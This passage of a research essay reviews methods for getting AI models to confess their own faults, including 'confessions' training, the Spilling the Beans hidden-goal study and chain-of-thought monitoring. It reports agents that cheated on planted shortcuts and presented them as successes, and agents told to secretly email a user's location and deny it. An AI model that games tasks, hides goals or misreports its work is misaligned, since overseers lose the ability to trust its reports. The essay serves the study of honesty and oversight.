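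A model can also know what it did without considering it a fault. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and examined what the agents wrote in 681 runs in which they had cheated. In 404 of these (59%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 291 (43%), it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. An honest report from one of these agents might describe the shortcut in full without admitting that it was wrong. OpenAI's format may help because it requires the model to compare its answer with each instruction, but the model still has to recognise that the shortcut breaks one of them.

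### Models with a secret to keep

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested models that did have a reason to lie. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answers a school-level question and the user then asks whether the answer was true. The assistant answers wrongly and admits it in half of the conversations, and answers correctly and confirms it in the rest. The training covered both of the assistant's turns, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

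The model then worked as an agent on longer tasks, with instructions to pursue a second goal, such as emailing the user's location to an outside address, and to keep that goal confidential. When the researchers asked about a hidden goal, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and claimed to have one when it didn't at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. When asked further questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

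Some of this may be disobedience, because confessing required the model to ignore an instruction. In a separate test, the trained model followed the developer's instructions over a conflicting request from the user 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed to the result but probably wasn't the main cause. The model also reported its secret instructions whether or not it had carried them out. The experiment therefore shows that the model would reveal what it had been told to do, but an audit also has to cover what it did.

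In one variation of this training, the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only to admit them. The benefit largely disappeared, so it seems to matter that the model learns to admit its own mistakes. OpenAI's method meets this condition, since the model confesses to faults in answers it has just written.

The other variation used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training the model to call its usual answers false, which was correct but contradicted what it seemed to believe, removed most of the benefit. Training it to call them true restored much of it. The training therefore carried over to the hidden goals mainly as a habit of reporting what the model believed. This limits what any confession can reveal. The model with the wrong discount rule from the opening section, for example, could report its beliefs honestly without confessing to any error.

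The hidden goals in this experiment were written in the prompt, and it may be harder for a model to describe a goal it acquired in training. To address this, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains many copies of a model, each with a different known behaviour, and then trains one small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. The researchers then attach the add-on to models that weren't used to train it and check whether the descriptions are right.

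Special training may not always be needed. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that asking a censored model to classify its own answer was a strong way to detect lies. Further training for general honesty improved on this for one Qwen model but not for another.

### Confessions and the chain of thought

A developer could also look for misconduct by reading the model's chain of thought. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the chain of thought, the confession or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, although the confession helped in some cases. Many of these tests measured whether something like a hint had influenced an answer, rather than whether the model had done anything wrong, so they didn't closely match what confessions are designed to report.

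A confession also follows a fixed format, so it may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, even though that problem might appear in the chain of thought. But confessions still worked when the model had answered without any chain of thought, so they could remain useful if future models reason in ways that people can't read.

OpenAI described the original work as a proof of concept, and in January 2026 Barak and colleagues were still planning to test it on a larger scale. Because the judge needs no answer key, they could add confessions to all of OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning instead of limiting them to special safety exercises.

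### Confessing in the same conversation

A confession comes right after the model's own answer, in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that models rate their own work more leniently in this setup, and they mention that confessions imply authorship in the same way.

Barak and colleagues see an advantage in the same arrangement. The model that confesses has the same weights as the model that answered and can draw on its internal processing of the task, including reasoning it never wrote down. Both effects could occur together. The model would then have more information about its faults than a fresh reader but judge them less serious.

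Training could offset the leniency. A model that plays down a fault loses reward whenever the judge notices, so it should learn to be stricter. DeepSeek's proof writer had the same incentive. The judge didn't write the answer, so it shouldn't share the model's bias towards it. But training can correct only the leniency that the judge detects, and a false word count is easier to detect than a serious security risk that the model describes as moderate.

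To test whether confession training removes the bias, an experimenter could take answers with known faults and compare the model's confessions with its verdicts in a fresh context, both before and after the training. The invented figures below show the share of faults the model would report.

| | In its confession | In a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 75% |
| After training, if it removes the leniency | 80% | 80% |
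| After training, if it only makes the model more thorough | 80% | 95% |

Confessions improve by 20 points in both cases, so an experimenter who measured only confessions couldn't tell the cases apart. The test would also need some sound answers, to catch a model that confesses to everything. Since a confessing model may have access to its earlier reasoning, the experimenter should run the fresh-context review both with and without the chain of thought.

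Barak and colleagues raise the related question of whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own transcripts than for another model's, but leave it for later work. Li and colleagues' hidden-goal tasks provide some evidence. When their trained model answered questions about transcripts from the original GPT-4.1, it detected slightly fewer hidden goals and revealed considerably fewer details than it did for its own transcripts. If leniency towards its own work had been the main influence, it should have done better on the original model's transcripts. But the two models were closely related, and the comparison did not vary whether the model read the transcript in a fresh context.
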